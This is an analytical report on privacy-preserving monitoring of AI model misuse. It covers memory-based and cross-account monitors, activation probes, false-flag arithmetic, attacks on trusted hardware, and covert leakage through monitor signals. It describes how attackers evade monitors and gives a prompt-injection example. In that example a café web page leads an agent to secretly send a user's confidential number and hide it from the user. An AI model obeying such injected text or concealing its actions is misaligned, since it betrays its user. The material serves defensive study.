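Engineers can address several of the objections. If a sealed monitor on secure hardware checks each conversation and stores nothing, contractors can't read the conversations and a court can't order the provider to hand over copies. Remote attestation and a public log of approved software could show users when the rules changed and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Where the rules must stay secret, the system could require several independent bodies to approve each change. Apple's 2021 plan included a similar safeguard, using only images listed by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. More accurate monitors would also report fewer innocent people.

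None of this prevents a legislature from ordering a wider search. A public log would reveal the order, which might help voters resist it, but the scanner would already be in place.

Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. An employee who wants advice on exposing a company's wrongdoing has much more to fear from a monitor that correctly recognises a leak and alerts the employer than from one that misses most things. In *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*, an interview with Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Marlinspike argued that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. People who share that view object to searching everyone without suspicion, even if the search makes no mistakes. The European Parliament's demand for a judge's approval would meet their objection through law rather than technology, but it would give up the warnings that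 come only from reading the conversations of people nobody yet suspects.

Advocates have much less reason to oppose a filter that blocks dangerous requests without reporting them to anyone, because it avoids most of these objections. Their case is also weaker when the account holder asks for monitoring. A bank that wants alerts about stolen credentials has agreed to the search, even if the clients whose records pass through its account have not. Consumers have not asked for monitoring, and they confide the most personal things. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic offer their new privacy controls to business customers, while ordinary users of ChatGPT and Claude still rely on the companies' policies about who may read their conversations.

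## How much detection is lost when the monitor sees or remembers less

A filter that blocks dangerous requests without reporting them would satisfy many opponents of scanning, but it would miss some harm. How much it misses depends on the kind of harm. A request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous on its own, so a monitor has to read it but doesn't have to remember it. The theft from the bank becomes apparent only from requests made over several nights, so a monitor needs some record of the earlier ones. Someone with access to the bank's staff records may then have to check that it wasn't an approved test.

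Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its announcement how many attacks a monitor without memory would miss. Researchers have measured parts of that loss in detection, mostly on artificial attacks.

### What a monitor misses without memory

Even within one conversation, a monitor that judges each step separately can fail completely. *NEXUS* (2026) reports a test of a monitor for AI agents on 120 multi-turn conversations. The monitor caught every critical turn when it kept a record of earlier turns, such as which sensitive data the agent had already seen. It missed them all without that record, because no single step contained the whole unsafe pattern. The perfect score suggests that the test closely matched the monitor's rules, so real conversations would probably be harder.

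A monitor can remember earlier turns without the provider storing anything after the conversation ends, but remembering earlier conversations requires storage. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much remembering earlier conversations improves detection. They ran three monitors, all based on the same language model, on 336 scenarios, some of which spread a harmful task over several sessions of one user. A monitor that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. A second monitor picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together. It caught 72.0% of the attacks.

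The third monitor, Magnet, keeps no messages. Experts first list the components that each known type of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and ticks the components that the user has obtained. The ticks stay on the user's record, and Magnet flags the user once they cover a set fraction of any one attack's list. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. Deliberately cluttering users' histories lowered its detection rate from 73% to 66%, and the 20-message monitor's from 59% to 43%.

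Keeping only a row of ticks therefore detected attacks at least as well as keeping selected text. However, the tests covered only two types of attack, and Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into steps.

Storing everything may even make a monitor worse. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested one language model as a monitor on 26 attacks, after a second model had reworded many of the sessions to look like authorised work. The monitor caught 14 attacks when it judged one session at a time, 13 when it saw the complete log, and 19 when it saw only the 50 highest-ranked messages. The complete log fitted easily into the model's working memory, so the problem was the amount of harmless material around the evidence. On 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks, the 50-message selection caused three false alarms, compared with seven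 for the complete log and nine for single sessions.

These differences could partly be luck, since they come from only 26 attacks and one family of models. But they weaken one argument for keeping every conversation, which is that a monitor detects more when it has more text. They don't affect the argument that a provider may need to search old conversations for something it has just learned about.

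### Following an attack across accounts

Keeping a record of each user helps little if an attacker splits the work among several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that groups related requests from all accounts in real time (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026).

An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. The system then turns the request and its context into an embedding, as Clio does, and finds the existing cluster whose centre is closest. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise, it joins the closest cluster and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. The system updates its clusters with every request, whereas Clio groups a finished batch of conversations.

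Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries, without duplicates. A language model reads a new request alongside these entries and decides whether to allow it. This happens when the request looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or when the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious entries whose scores add up to more than a set threshold.

The researchers hid 50 simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic from coding agents and web chats. They used 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

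| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | One conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
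| 100, more sensitive setting | Clusters across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Brown and colleagues found that an ordinary monitor caught more than half of the attacks they tested, although they call such monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only across accounts. The monitor needs to recognise only one suspicious request to catch an attack, so the attacker has to keep every request from looking suspicious. Adding shared memory raised the detection rate by about 11 percentage points at the same rate of false refusals, or halved false refusals at the same detection rate.

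The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The false refusal rate of 1.47% would also be hard to accept, because 14,700 of every million harmless conversations would contain a refusal.

Shared memory also made detection earlier. At the slow end of the range, the cluster monitor let through about 25 harmful steps before it refused one, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught fewer attacks. The cluster monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests. It compares each new request only with the cluster centres, so the amount of computation depends on the number of clusters rather than the number of past conversations, and the language model rarely has to run.

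Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak try variants of it across several sessions and accounts. This supports Anthropic's claim that repeated attempts are easier to recognise when viewed together. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who works hard enough can still hide the evidence.

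A monitor of this kind needs traffic from every account, so only the provider or a cloud company could run it. The cluster results are the best available estimate of how much detection Anthropic's and OpenAI's new systems lose by keeping each customer's records separate. They come from simulated traffic, though, so the loss of about ten points could be larger or smaller on a real service.

### Whether cluster records could replace stored conversations

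A provider might keep Brown and colleagues' clusters instead of a month of conversations, because the clusters are much smaller. Each cluster has a centre, suspiciousness scores, session identifiers and excerpts from the most suspicious conversations. The only trace of most harmless conversations would be a slight change in a cluster's centre, and the provider could delete their text at once.

The language model cannot judge whether the requests belong to one attack without reading the passages, so this design stores less text but still stores some. The passages it keeps are also the ones most likely to embarrass an innocent customer, such as a security team's notes on its own weaknesses. A provider could delete the passages and keep only the centres and scores. It would still see that a group of suspicious, related requests was growing and which sessions they came from, but the language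 model would have no text from which to judge what the group meant. Nobody has measured how much detection that version would lose.

Even records without any text would reveal information about users. Anyone with the same embedding program can embed a guess, such as "advice on the takeover of a named company", and check how close it is to a stored embedding. Session identifiers would then show which customers had asked about that subject. Magnet's ticks are harder to turn back into words, but they show what each user has obtained, and they never expire. A computer security teacher would accumulate many of them over the years.

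Neither kind of record lets a provider go back and search for a newly discovered detail, such as the address of an attacker's server, so investigators who learn of an attack afterwards would still need the text, which could come from the customer's own logs if the customer is willing to share them. Compact records could, however, take over much of the routine detection that Anthropic's 30-day rule was meant to support.

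### Whether the warning comes in time

A monitor can be useless if it identifies an attack only after the data is gone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore tests whether a monitor raises a flag and when it raises the first one. The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user leads the agent towards a harmful goal in small steps. In others, the harmful instruction reaches the agent through a tool, such as in an email it opens, without the user's knowledge. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

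Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the goal. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls inside this window. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would have interrupted the agent before it did anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would have come after the data was sent.

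The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table shows four that all used Google's Gemma 4 language model and were set to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Harm in small steps: caught | Harm in small steps: first flag on time | Hidden instruction: caught | Hidden instruction: first flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
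| The content of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | No usable setting |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that another program picked from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Which monitor is best depends on what a provider wants. The monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation caught the most harm done in small steps, but it had the worst timing and was close to chance on hidden instructions. Judging the agent's action worked well on both. The monitor that saw only the latest message missed about 16 percentage points more of the harm done in small steps than the one that judged the latest action in context. This difference is a rough estimate of how much detection is lost when a monitor doesn't have the earlier part of a conversation.

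The monitor that judged only selected quotes caught almost as much as the monitors that read everything, and it had the best timing on harm that came in small steps. A provider concerned about privacy might want to keep only such quotes, but the program that selects them still has to read the whole conversation.

When harm was done in small steps, almost all of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparations that were harmless in themselves. Counting flags up to four messages early as on time raised the examined monitors' timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. A security team trying to stop a theft may welcome an early flag, but flagging early can also mean reporting someone who hasn't yet done anything wrong.

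Refusals caused a similar problem. When the agent declined a request at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, which is right for a monitor meant to stop an agent. But a provider looking for malicious customers would probably want to know about someone who asked for help with an attack, even if the model refused.

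A single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools' replies, and language models decided where each harm window began. The 10% limit on false positives is also very high. Pramod and colleagues describe it as a budget for human review, and it would allow 100,000 flags on a million harmless conversations.

OpenAI found the same need for context in monitoring its own agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of steps before restoring limited access.

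### Reading the model's internal state

An activation monitor, or probe, is a small program that estimates whether a conversation has become harmful. It reads activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes each token and uses to choose the next one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the model normally discards these numbers after using them. A probe reads them before they are discarded, so the text doesn't have to be read a second time.

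In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. It updates its score at every token and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers, which it resets for each new conversation. It can raise an alert while Beam is still reading a request or writing an answer, without needing a stored copy of either.

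Alfano and colleagues set the probe to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the best of three language models that read the text. The probe was only slightly better at identifying which sessions contained any harm, catching 94.1% of them compared with 92.6% for the same language model. Its main advantage is therefore in locating the harm, which matters if a provider wants to stop one answer without ending the whole session.

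The probe raised its first flag within the first harmful passage in 56% of the 2,828 harmful sessions. The first flag came later in 28% and earlier in 10%, and the probe raised no flag in the remaining 6%.

The probe slowed Beam down very little when it had its own graphics processor. With 64 users at once, the system produced 0.6% less text per second. When the probe shared a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

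The probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users (0.56%). A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.09%. The three language models flagged between 0% and 0.09% at the looser threshold, but they judged whole sessions, while the probe had to decide as each token arrived. The probe flagged 6.93% of the harmless sessions in the part of the main test that came from deployed systems, so 0.56% is a favourable figure.

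Probes use little compute but make more mistakes, so developers often use them to decide which cases to send to a monitor that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that passing 8% of cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar two-stage system at Anthropic for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two stages tend to make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. In a month-long trial on live Claude traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used.

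These monitors suit services that promise to store nothing. However, only the model's operator can read its activations, so a bank that rents a model cannot build its own probe for it. The probe also retains nothing between conversations, so it would treat the thief's requests on different nights as unrelated.

The third limit is the data needed to build a probe. More than half of the 52,387 conversations used to train Reflection AI's probe came from deployed systems, and Alfano and colleagues found that these examples improved its coverage beyond what synthetic conversations provided. A monitor that stores no text may therefore depend on conversations that someone stored earlier. If every customer moved to zero retention, a provider would have to rely on artificial attacks, volunteers or consumers' conversations to update its probes.

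### When most flags are false

The earlier example of human review assumed that a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a thousand. The 0.56% that Alfano and colleagues measured is more than five times higher. If a provider runs their probe on a million harmless sessions and 100 harmful ones, and it catches 90 of the harmful ones, the number of false flags is

0.56% × 1,000,000 = 5,600

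and the share of flags that are real is

90 / (90 + 5,600) ≈ 1.6%

For every criminal it finds, the monitor would flag about 62 innocent users. Because the 0.56% comes from only 18 flagged sessions, the true number of false flags could reasonably be from about 3,500 to 8,800.

The stricter threshold would cut the false flags to 900, but in the main test it reduced the share of harmful sessions caught from 94% to 80%. If it caught 80 harmful sessions, about 8% of all flags would be real.

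Anthropic's much lower rate of 0.05% is per query rather than per session. If a session had ten queries and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a false refusal, about 0.5% of harmless sessions would contain one. That is close to the probe's rate on coding sessions, although the two systems detect different harms.

Human reviewers can sort real flags from false ones, but if the million sessions arrived in a day and each flag took five minutes to check, the provider would need about 58 people working eight-hour days. Those reviewers would spend nearly all their time reading the conversations of innocent people, which is a strong privacy argument against sending every flag to a human, even where the provider is allowed to.

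If nobody at the provider may look at flagged conversations, a second automated monitor can separate many of the real flags from the false ones. If it confirmed 90% of the real flags and dismissed 99% of the false ones, the provider would be left with 81 real flags and 56 false ones, so about 59% would be real. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both would probably wrongly flag a security researcher who studies real malware.

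Keeping a count of each account's flags, but no text, would also reduce false alarms. If a provider acted only after two flagged sessions from the same account, and false flags were random, it would act on only about 31 in a million harmless accounts with two sessions each. The actual number would be higher because false flags recur on the same accounts, such as that of a security researcher who triggers the monitor every week.

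Customers can do the remaining checks more easily than the provider can. If attacks were as common as in the example, a firm with 10,000 sessions a month would get about 56 false flags and roughly one real one. That is two or three flags each working day, and its staff could often settle one by asking the engineer concerned. Sending flags to the customer therefore loses less detection than it first appears to, as long as the customer is honest and has someone to check them. People who use a chatbot at home have no security team, so if nobody at the provider can look at flagged sessions, the service has to rely on automated checks alone.

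A provider's response to a flag should therefore depend on who or what has checked it. An unchecked flag can justify pausing an agent or asking the user to confirm an action, but not closing an account or calling the police. A human reader is most needed when the harm calls for a severe response and an innocent explanation is plausible.

### What each position gives up

In the table below, "measured" means that someone has tested the relevant kind of monitor or calculation, often on artificial data, though not necessarily in a company's current product. "Inferred" means that the judgement follows from how the design works.

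| Position | A single dangerous request | An attack spread over sessions or accounts | An agent that exceeds its authority | Failure rates and unfair outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep conversations for a limited time | Good, but needs no stored text (measured) | Strongest, because investigators can search again later (inferred); memory improves detection (measured) | Good, and records help explain what happened (inferred) | Rates possible; unfairness needs data on groups (inferred) |
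| Automated review that releases a short signal | Good, but most first flags are false (measured) | Good for one user's sessions if the monitor has memory (measured); weak across customers (inferred) | Good if the monitor sees the agent's actions (measured on simulated agents) | Counts of flags only (inferred) |
| Report only aggregate patterns | Poor, because one case disappears in the total (inferred) | Gave investigators useful leads with privacy protections off (measured); poor with them on (inferred) | Rates only, after the event (inferred) | Good for common patterns (measured); poor for rare ones (inferred) |
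| Let outsiders compute on hidden data | Poor, because the parties choose questions in advance (inferred) | Possible if firms agree on what to compare (inferred) | Rates only (inferred) | Good for differences by age and gender (measured) |
| Prove which model and monitor ran | Same as the monitor it certifies (inferred) | Same as the monitor, which must also prove that its memory is current (inferred) | Same as the monitor (inferred) | None unless the certified program counts outcomes (inferred) |
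| No scanning | Only the model's own refusals (inferred) | None by the provider (inferred) | Left to the user or deployer (inferred) | Left to surveys, complaints and deployers' own records (inferred) |

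## Whether sealed hardware and narrow signals keep data private

Automated review loses little ability to detect risk because a program still reads the conversations. It protects privacy only if nothing but the agreed signal leaves the program. A provider that wanted to learn more could break into the hardware, alter the program, or collect enough permitted signals to infer private information from them together.

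### Attacks on the memory of sealed machines

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the data it keeps in a server's main memory, so a technician who taps the memory should see only scrambled data. But *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that on servers, identical data at the same memory address always produces the same scrambled text as long as the key stays the same. An attacker can't decrypt that text directly, but can recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets. Intel's older design for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, connect the move away from that design to a push to expand encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

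Server TEEs also can't check that the data they read back is the latest version. If someone blocks a write, the processor decrypts the old data and continues running.

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks based on these weaknesses. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Servers affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
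|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to protected memory on Intel |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD TEE |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | $159 | Private memory and forged attestation on Intel |

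The low prices matter because earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, according to Chuang and colleagues. The Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap's equipment came from second-hand electronics, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers had the key within 45 minutes. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, but a server's operator already has that control.

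A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a stolen page of memory. Whoever holds it can sign a certificate for any program on any computer. The customer's software would accept the signature and send its data to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues took their keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They then presented a certificate from a different computer to pass the attestation check for NVIDIA's confidential graphics processors (GPUs) while running AI software outside any TEE.

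De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, went further by making selected writes to memory disappear. On an Intel server, they switched a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode, copied its memory in readable form and then restored the original settings, so the victim saw no sign of it. They also made a virtual machine running their own software present the fingerprint of a trusted one. A provider that did this could run a monitor that copied out whole conversations, while every customer's check still showed the approved version.

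### When the attacker owns the machine

Intel and AMD say these products are not meant to protect against physical attacks. Intel (2025) did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left that position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for the same reason. AMD did release updates against a different physical attack in December 2025, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that attack as out of scope too. But Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a full repair has to wait for new chips. A stricter memory mode on Intel's newer processors would have stopped De Meulemeester and colleagues from opening the victim's machine, but not from forging their own machine's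 fingerprint.

The chip makers' answer is reasonable if the attacker is another customer of the same cloud or a hacker in another country, since neither can get into a guarded data centre with a circuit board. But confidential inference is supposed to keep out the operator, who owns the building, employs the technicians and can take as long as necessary. Allen and colleagues note that TEE designers gave up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed, and that customers must therefore trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker.

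How much physical attacks matter depends on who runs the servers. Meta's private AI chats on WhatsApp run on AMD processors. If those machines are in Meta's own data centres, the promise that Meta cannot read the chats depends partly on Meta not using a kind of physical attack that AMD does not claim to stop. A provider that rents sealed servers from Amazon or Microsoft would find it harder to cheat, because it would need the cloud company's help to reach the hardware. A bank that worries mainly about its AI provider is therefore better protected by a TEE in a data centre the provider doesn't run than by the same TEE in one it does.

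De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get the necessary access, including rogue technicians, someone who tampers with parts in transit, and law-enforcement agencies that compel it. Installing their interposer takes one short visit, after which the attack runs entirely in software. A sealed service that stores nothing still has an advantage over one that keeps a month of readable logs, because an interposer installed today can't recover last month's conversations, though it could expose later ones.

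Customers can at least check where a chip is. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now verify that a TEE is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only processors whose location they know. Intel similarly suggests that owners identify their machines through the certificates they hold. These checks stop someone who runs a forged TEE at home with a stolen key, but they don't restrain the data centre's owner.

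### Attacks that leave the case closed

Some recent attacks need no interposer, and chip makers do treat these as their responsibility. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gave a malicious cloud host read and write access to AMD's protected virtual machines and let it forge attestation, as Tom's Hardware reported. Two more attacks followed in November, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

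Mior interferes with an AMD processor while the processor sets up its protections. To use it, an operator must control the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines), the startup firmware and a device such as a graphics card. In tests on one recent AMD chip, the researchers read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless program's fingerprint into a malicious virtual machine. Skyfall requires control of only the hypervisor. It recovered data that a protected machine had left in the processor's cache, including a disk-encryption key.

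AMD lists low-level fixes, dated August 12, 2026, for both attacks. It planned to send the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Server makers must then pass the updates on, so some machines will probably stay exposed for months. Customers who rely on AMD's TEEs should ask their provider which version it runs.

A host may also learn sensitive information without reading memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes a paper in which researchers inferred sensitive data from a protected machine's cache use and timing. Intel says careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this, while AMD's *TDXRay* classifies the techniques as known and out of scope for its own chips. Whoever writes the monitor is then responsible for preventing these leaks. For example, if a monitor takes longer over conversations about one subject, its timing could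 reveal the subject even though its output doesn't.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, and reading a customer's prompts this way would take more effort and carry more legal risk than opening an unprotected log. Sealed hardware still prevents casual access by employees, but it doesn't justify some providers' stronger claim that the operator is unable to read the data.

### What attestation leaves open

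Even on perfect hardware, attestation shows only which program a machine loaded and its settings at startup. Shiina and colleagues point out that running a program in a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk, so someone has to check its behaviour separately.

They demonstrate the problem with an AI agent in a sealed machine. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number and asks it not to share it. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains an instruction to send the remembered number to another address without mentioning it. The agent sends the number and tells the user only the opening hours. Attestation would have found nothing wrong, because the machine was running exactly the software it was supposed to run.

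A monitor built on a language model could fail in a similar way. The fingerprint can establish which weights the model uses, but an inspector can't tell from billions of numbers how the model will label every conversation. Ordinary code is easier to review, though there is a lot of it. The parts of Shiina and colleagues' agent that handle users' data contain 184 lines, but they call on other libraries, so the automatic checker had to follow 41,622 elementary statements, which took just under eight minutes. The checker did not examine the program that runs the language model. The researchers assume that this program keeps each user's data separate and sends nothing outside.

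Most customers will rely on someone else's review. Publishing the source code lets any expert review it but doesn't ensure that one will. A paid auditor will review the code, but usually only one version, and the provider chooses the auditor. The best arrangement for a bank would be an auditor whom customers appoint jointly and who must approve each version before the customers' software accepts its fingerprint.

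That arrangement slows down emergency changes to the detection rules. The provider can avoid this delay by leaving the rules out of the fingerprint and loading them after startup as ordinary data. It could then respond to a new attack within minutes, but it could also switch from looking for malware to looking for news of a merger without changing the fingerprint.

A compromise would let new rules take effect immediately but require the provider to publish a fingerprint of each set at the same time and release the rules themselves later, perhaps after 90 days. Customers could then check the rules against the fingerprints and see what the monitor had been set to detect, while attackers would learn only rules that were three months old. Customers would discover an abuse too late to prevent it, but a provider that expected to be caught would have less reason to abuse the monitor.

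An attacker can also let a customer verify a genuine TEE and then divert the customer's data to a different machine, according to research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the certificate to the connection, and none prevented the attack, SC Media reported in *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI features on WhatsApp.

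### How short signals add up

Suppose that the hardware holds and the code is honest. The bank's monitor returns one of 64 values after every review, and one of them means that it found nothing. Each value carries at most six bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so after 1,000 reviews the most that the provider could have received is

1,000 × log₂ 64 = 6,000 bits

That is enough for about 750 characters of plain text, or a paragraph of some 125 words.

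An honest monitor would release much less, because most of its answers are predictable. If 99% of reviews find nothing and the rest are spread evenly over the other 63 values, the average review carries

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(63/0.01) ≈ 0.14 bits

This comes to about 140 bits in 1,000 reviews. The provider would learn roughly how often the bank's staff do something that looks dangerous, and what kind of danger it appears to be.

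The total can approach 6,000 bits if someone designs the monitor to leak. Each of the 64 values can stand for a letter, a digit or one of two punctuation marks, so an altered monitor could spell out a 16-character password in 16 reviews, and anyone watching the output would see what looked like 16 ordinary labels.

Someone at the provider could also extract a secret through an unaltered monitor by changing its rules. Suppose they want to know which of 1,000 companies a law firm's client plans to buy. They first tell the monitor to flag any conversation about buying a company in the first half of the list. Either answer rules out half the names, and the next rule splits the rest. Ten answers are enough to identify the company, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, even though none of them would name it. If the monitor can reread stored conversations, they could get all ten answers in one afternoon.

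Limiting the information in each signal doesn't limit the total that leaks about a customer over a year. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing restricts the signal from each review, but Shiina and colleagues describe the leakage from repeated reviews as an open issue.

A provider could accept a cap on the number of flags it receives. If at most ten of 1,000 reviews can produce a flag, reports can differ only in which reviews were flagged and which of the 63 values each flag had. That allows about 2¹³⁸ combinations, so the ceiling falls from 6,000 bits to about 138. That is still enough to reveal the takeover target or the password, but not a paragraph of text.

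The cap would weaken detection somewhat. Alfano and colleagues' probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions, and at that rate five or six of the ten flags would go to innocent work. An attacker could use up the rest with alarming but harmless requests before starting the real attack. The bank would still see every alert, since the cap only has to apply to what the provider receives, so little detection would be lost unless the customer itself were the suspect.

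Random noise has a larger drawback, because it can hide rare real flags. To give each yes-or-no flag differential privacy with ε = 1, the monitor would report the true result about 73% of the time and the opposite result otherwise. In 1,000 reviews with no real flags, the provider would receive about 269 flags. With five real ones, it would receive about 271, and it couldn't detect the difference because chance alone typically moves the total by about 14 in either direction. The ε = 1 guarantee also covers only a single answer, and over 1,000 reviews the privacy losses add up to ε = 1,000.

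Adding noise once, to a monthly count, works better. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a provider could easily distinguish a customer with 15 flags from one with 5. But the provider would see the count only at the end of the month and wouldn't know which conversations were flagged. It could ask the customer for an explanation, but it could not stop an attack in progress. A sensible design would send immediate, detailed alerts to the customer and only the noisy count to the provider, plus a few capped signals for the most severe harms.

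### CORDE

Shiina and colleagues propose a different remedy in CORDE, a system they published in November 2026. It lets any data derived from a user leave the sealed machine, but only after it has recorded the exact release in a log that the user can inspect.

CORDE has two main services, each in its own TEE. The inference service runs the model and the agent, and the ledger service keeps the log. When the agent needs to send something outside, such as a search query or a safety signal, it first submits to the ledger a record of the user, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The inference service releases the data only after the ledger has stored and confirmed the record, and only to the recipient named in it. A programming library enforces this order by marking every value that comes from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, and refusing to send a marked value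 without a confirmed record.

The provider runs the log, so CORDE also has to stop the provider from hiding entries. The ledger numbers each user's records consecutively and signs the latest number. If that number is 212, the user's software checks that records 1 to 212 are all there and unaltered. Each request includes a fresh random value, which stops the provider from replaying an old signature with a lower number. Before sending any data, the user's software confirms that the inference service writes to the same log the user will later read, so the provider can't keep two logs and show the user the cleaner one.

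Data could also leak through saved conversations, since a different program might open them while the user is offline. To prevent this, the ledger holds their keys and releases a key only to an approved copy of the inference service that is tied to the same log.

The researchers tested CORDE on 723 agent tasks in simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 154.34 seconds with recording and 153.66 seconds without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each task made about 18.5 calls to outside services on average, and recording each call took about 43 milliseconds. All 13,402 calls matched a record in the log.

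The comparison system already ran in a TEE, so the 0.44% doesn't include any slowdown from the sealed hardware. The figure is also small partly because the model was slow. If the model had been ten times faster, the same records would have added about 5%. A 43-millisecond delay hardly matters for safety signals.

CORDE assumes that the provider would read private data if nobody could find out, but avoids anything that leaves evidence. This assumption fits a large company fairly well, since it has a reputation to protect, but is less convincing for a provider under secret government orders. The design also relies on the TEE's hardware and firmware being trustworthy, and does not address leaks through timing or anything recipients do with the data afterwards. The prototype ran on AMD's protected virtual machines, the technology that Mior attacks. An operator who could forge attestation could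 run a version of CORDE that released data without recording it.

CORDE would let the bank's security team list all 1,000 signals, calculate how much they might have revealed, and ask why the monitor had judged one conversation ten times in an afternoon. But it wouldn't prevent leakage. By the time anyone reads the record, the provider already has the data. A record of "category 7, severity 2" also doesn't show what rule produced it or whether it is part of a hidden code. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid hidden codes because the records would remain open to later scrutiny. But many users, especially consumers, will never open the log.

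Letting users see their logs can also help a wrongdoer. CORDE identifies users by their logins, so a thief with an engineer's credentials could open that engineer's log, see which request had triggered an alert and change tactics. The bank could reserve the log for its security team, but a consumer service has no such team. Delaying the safety records would avoid tipping off a suspect, but it would break CORDE's central guarantee that a user who asks for the records gets all of them. The design also doesn't cover computations that combine several users' data, such as those of a monitor that compares accounts.

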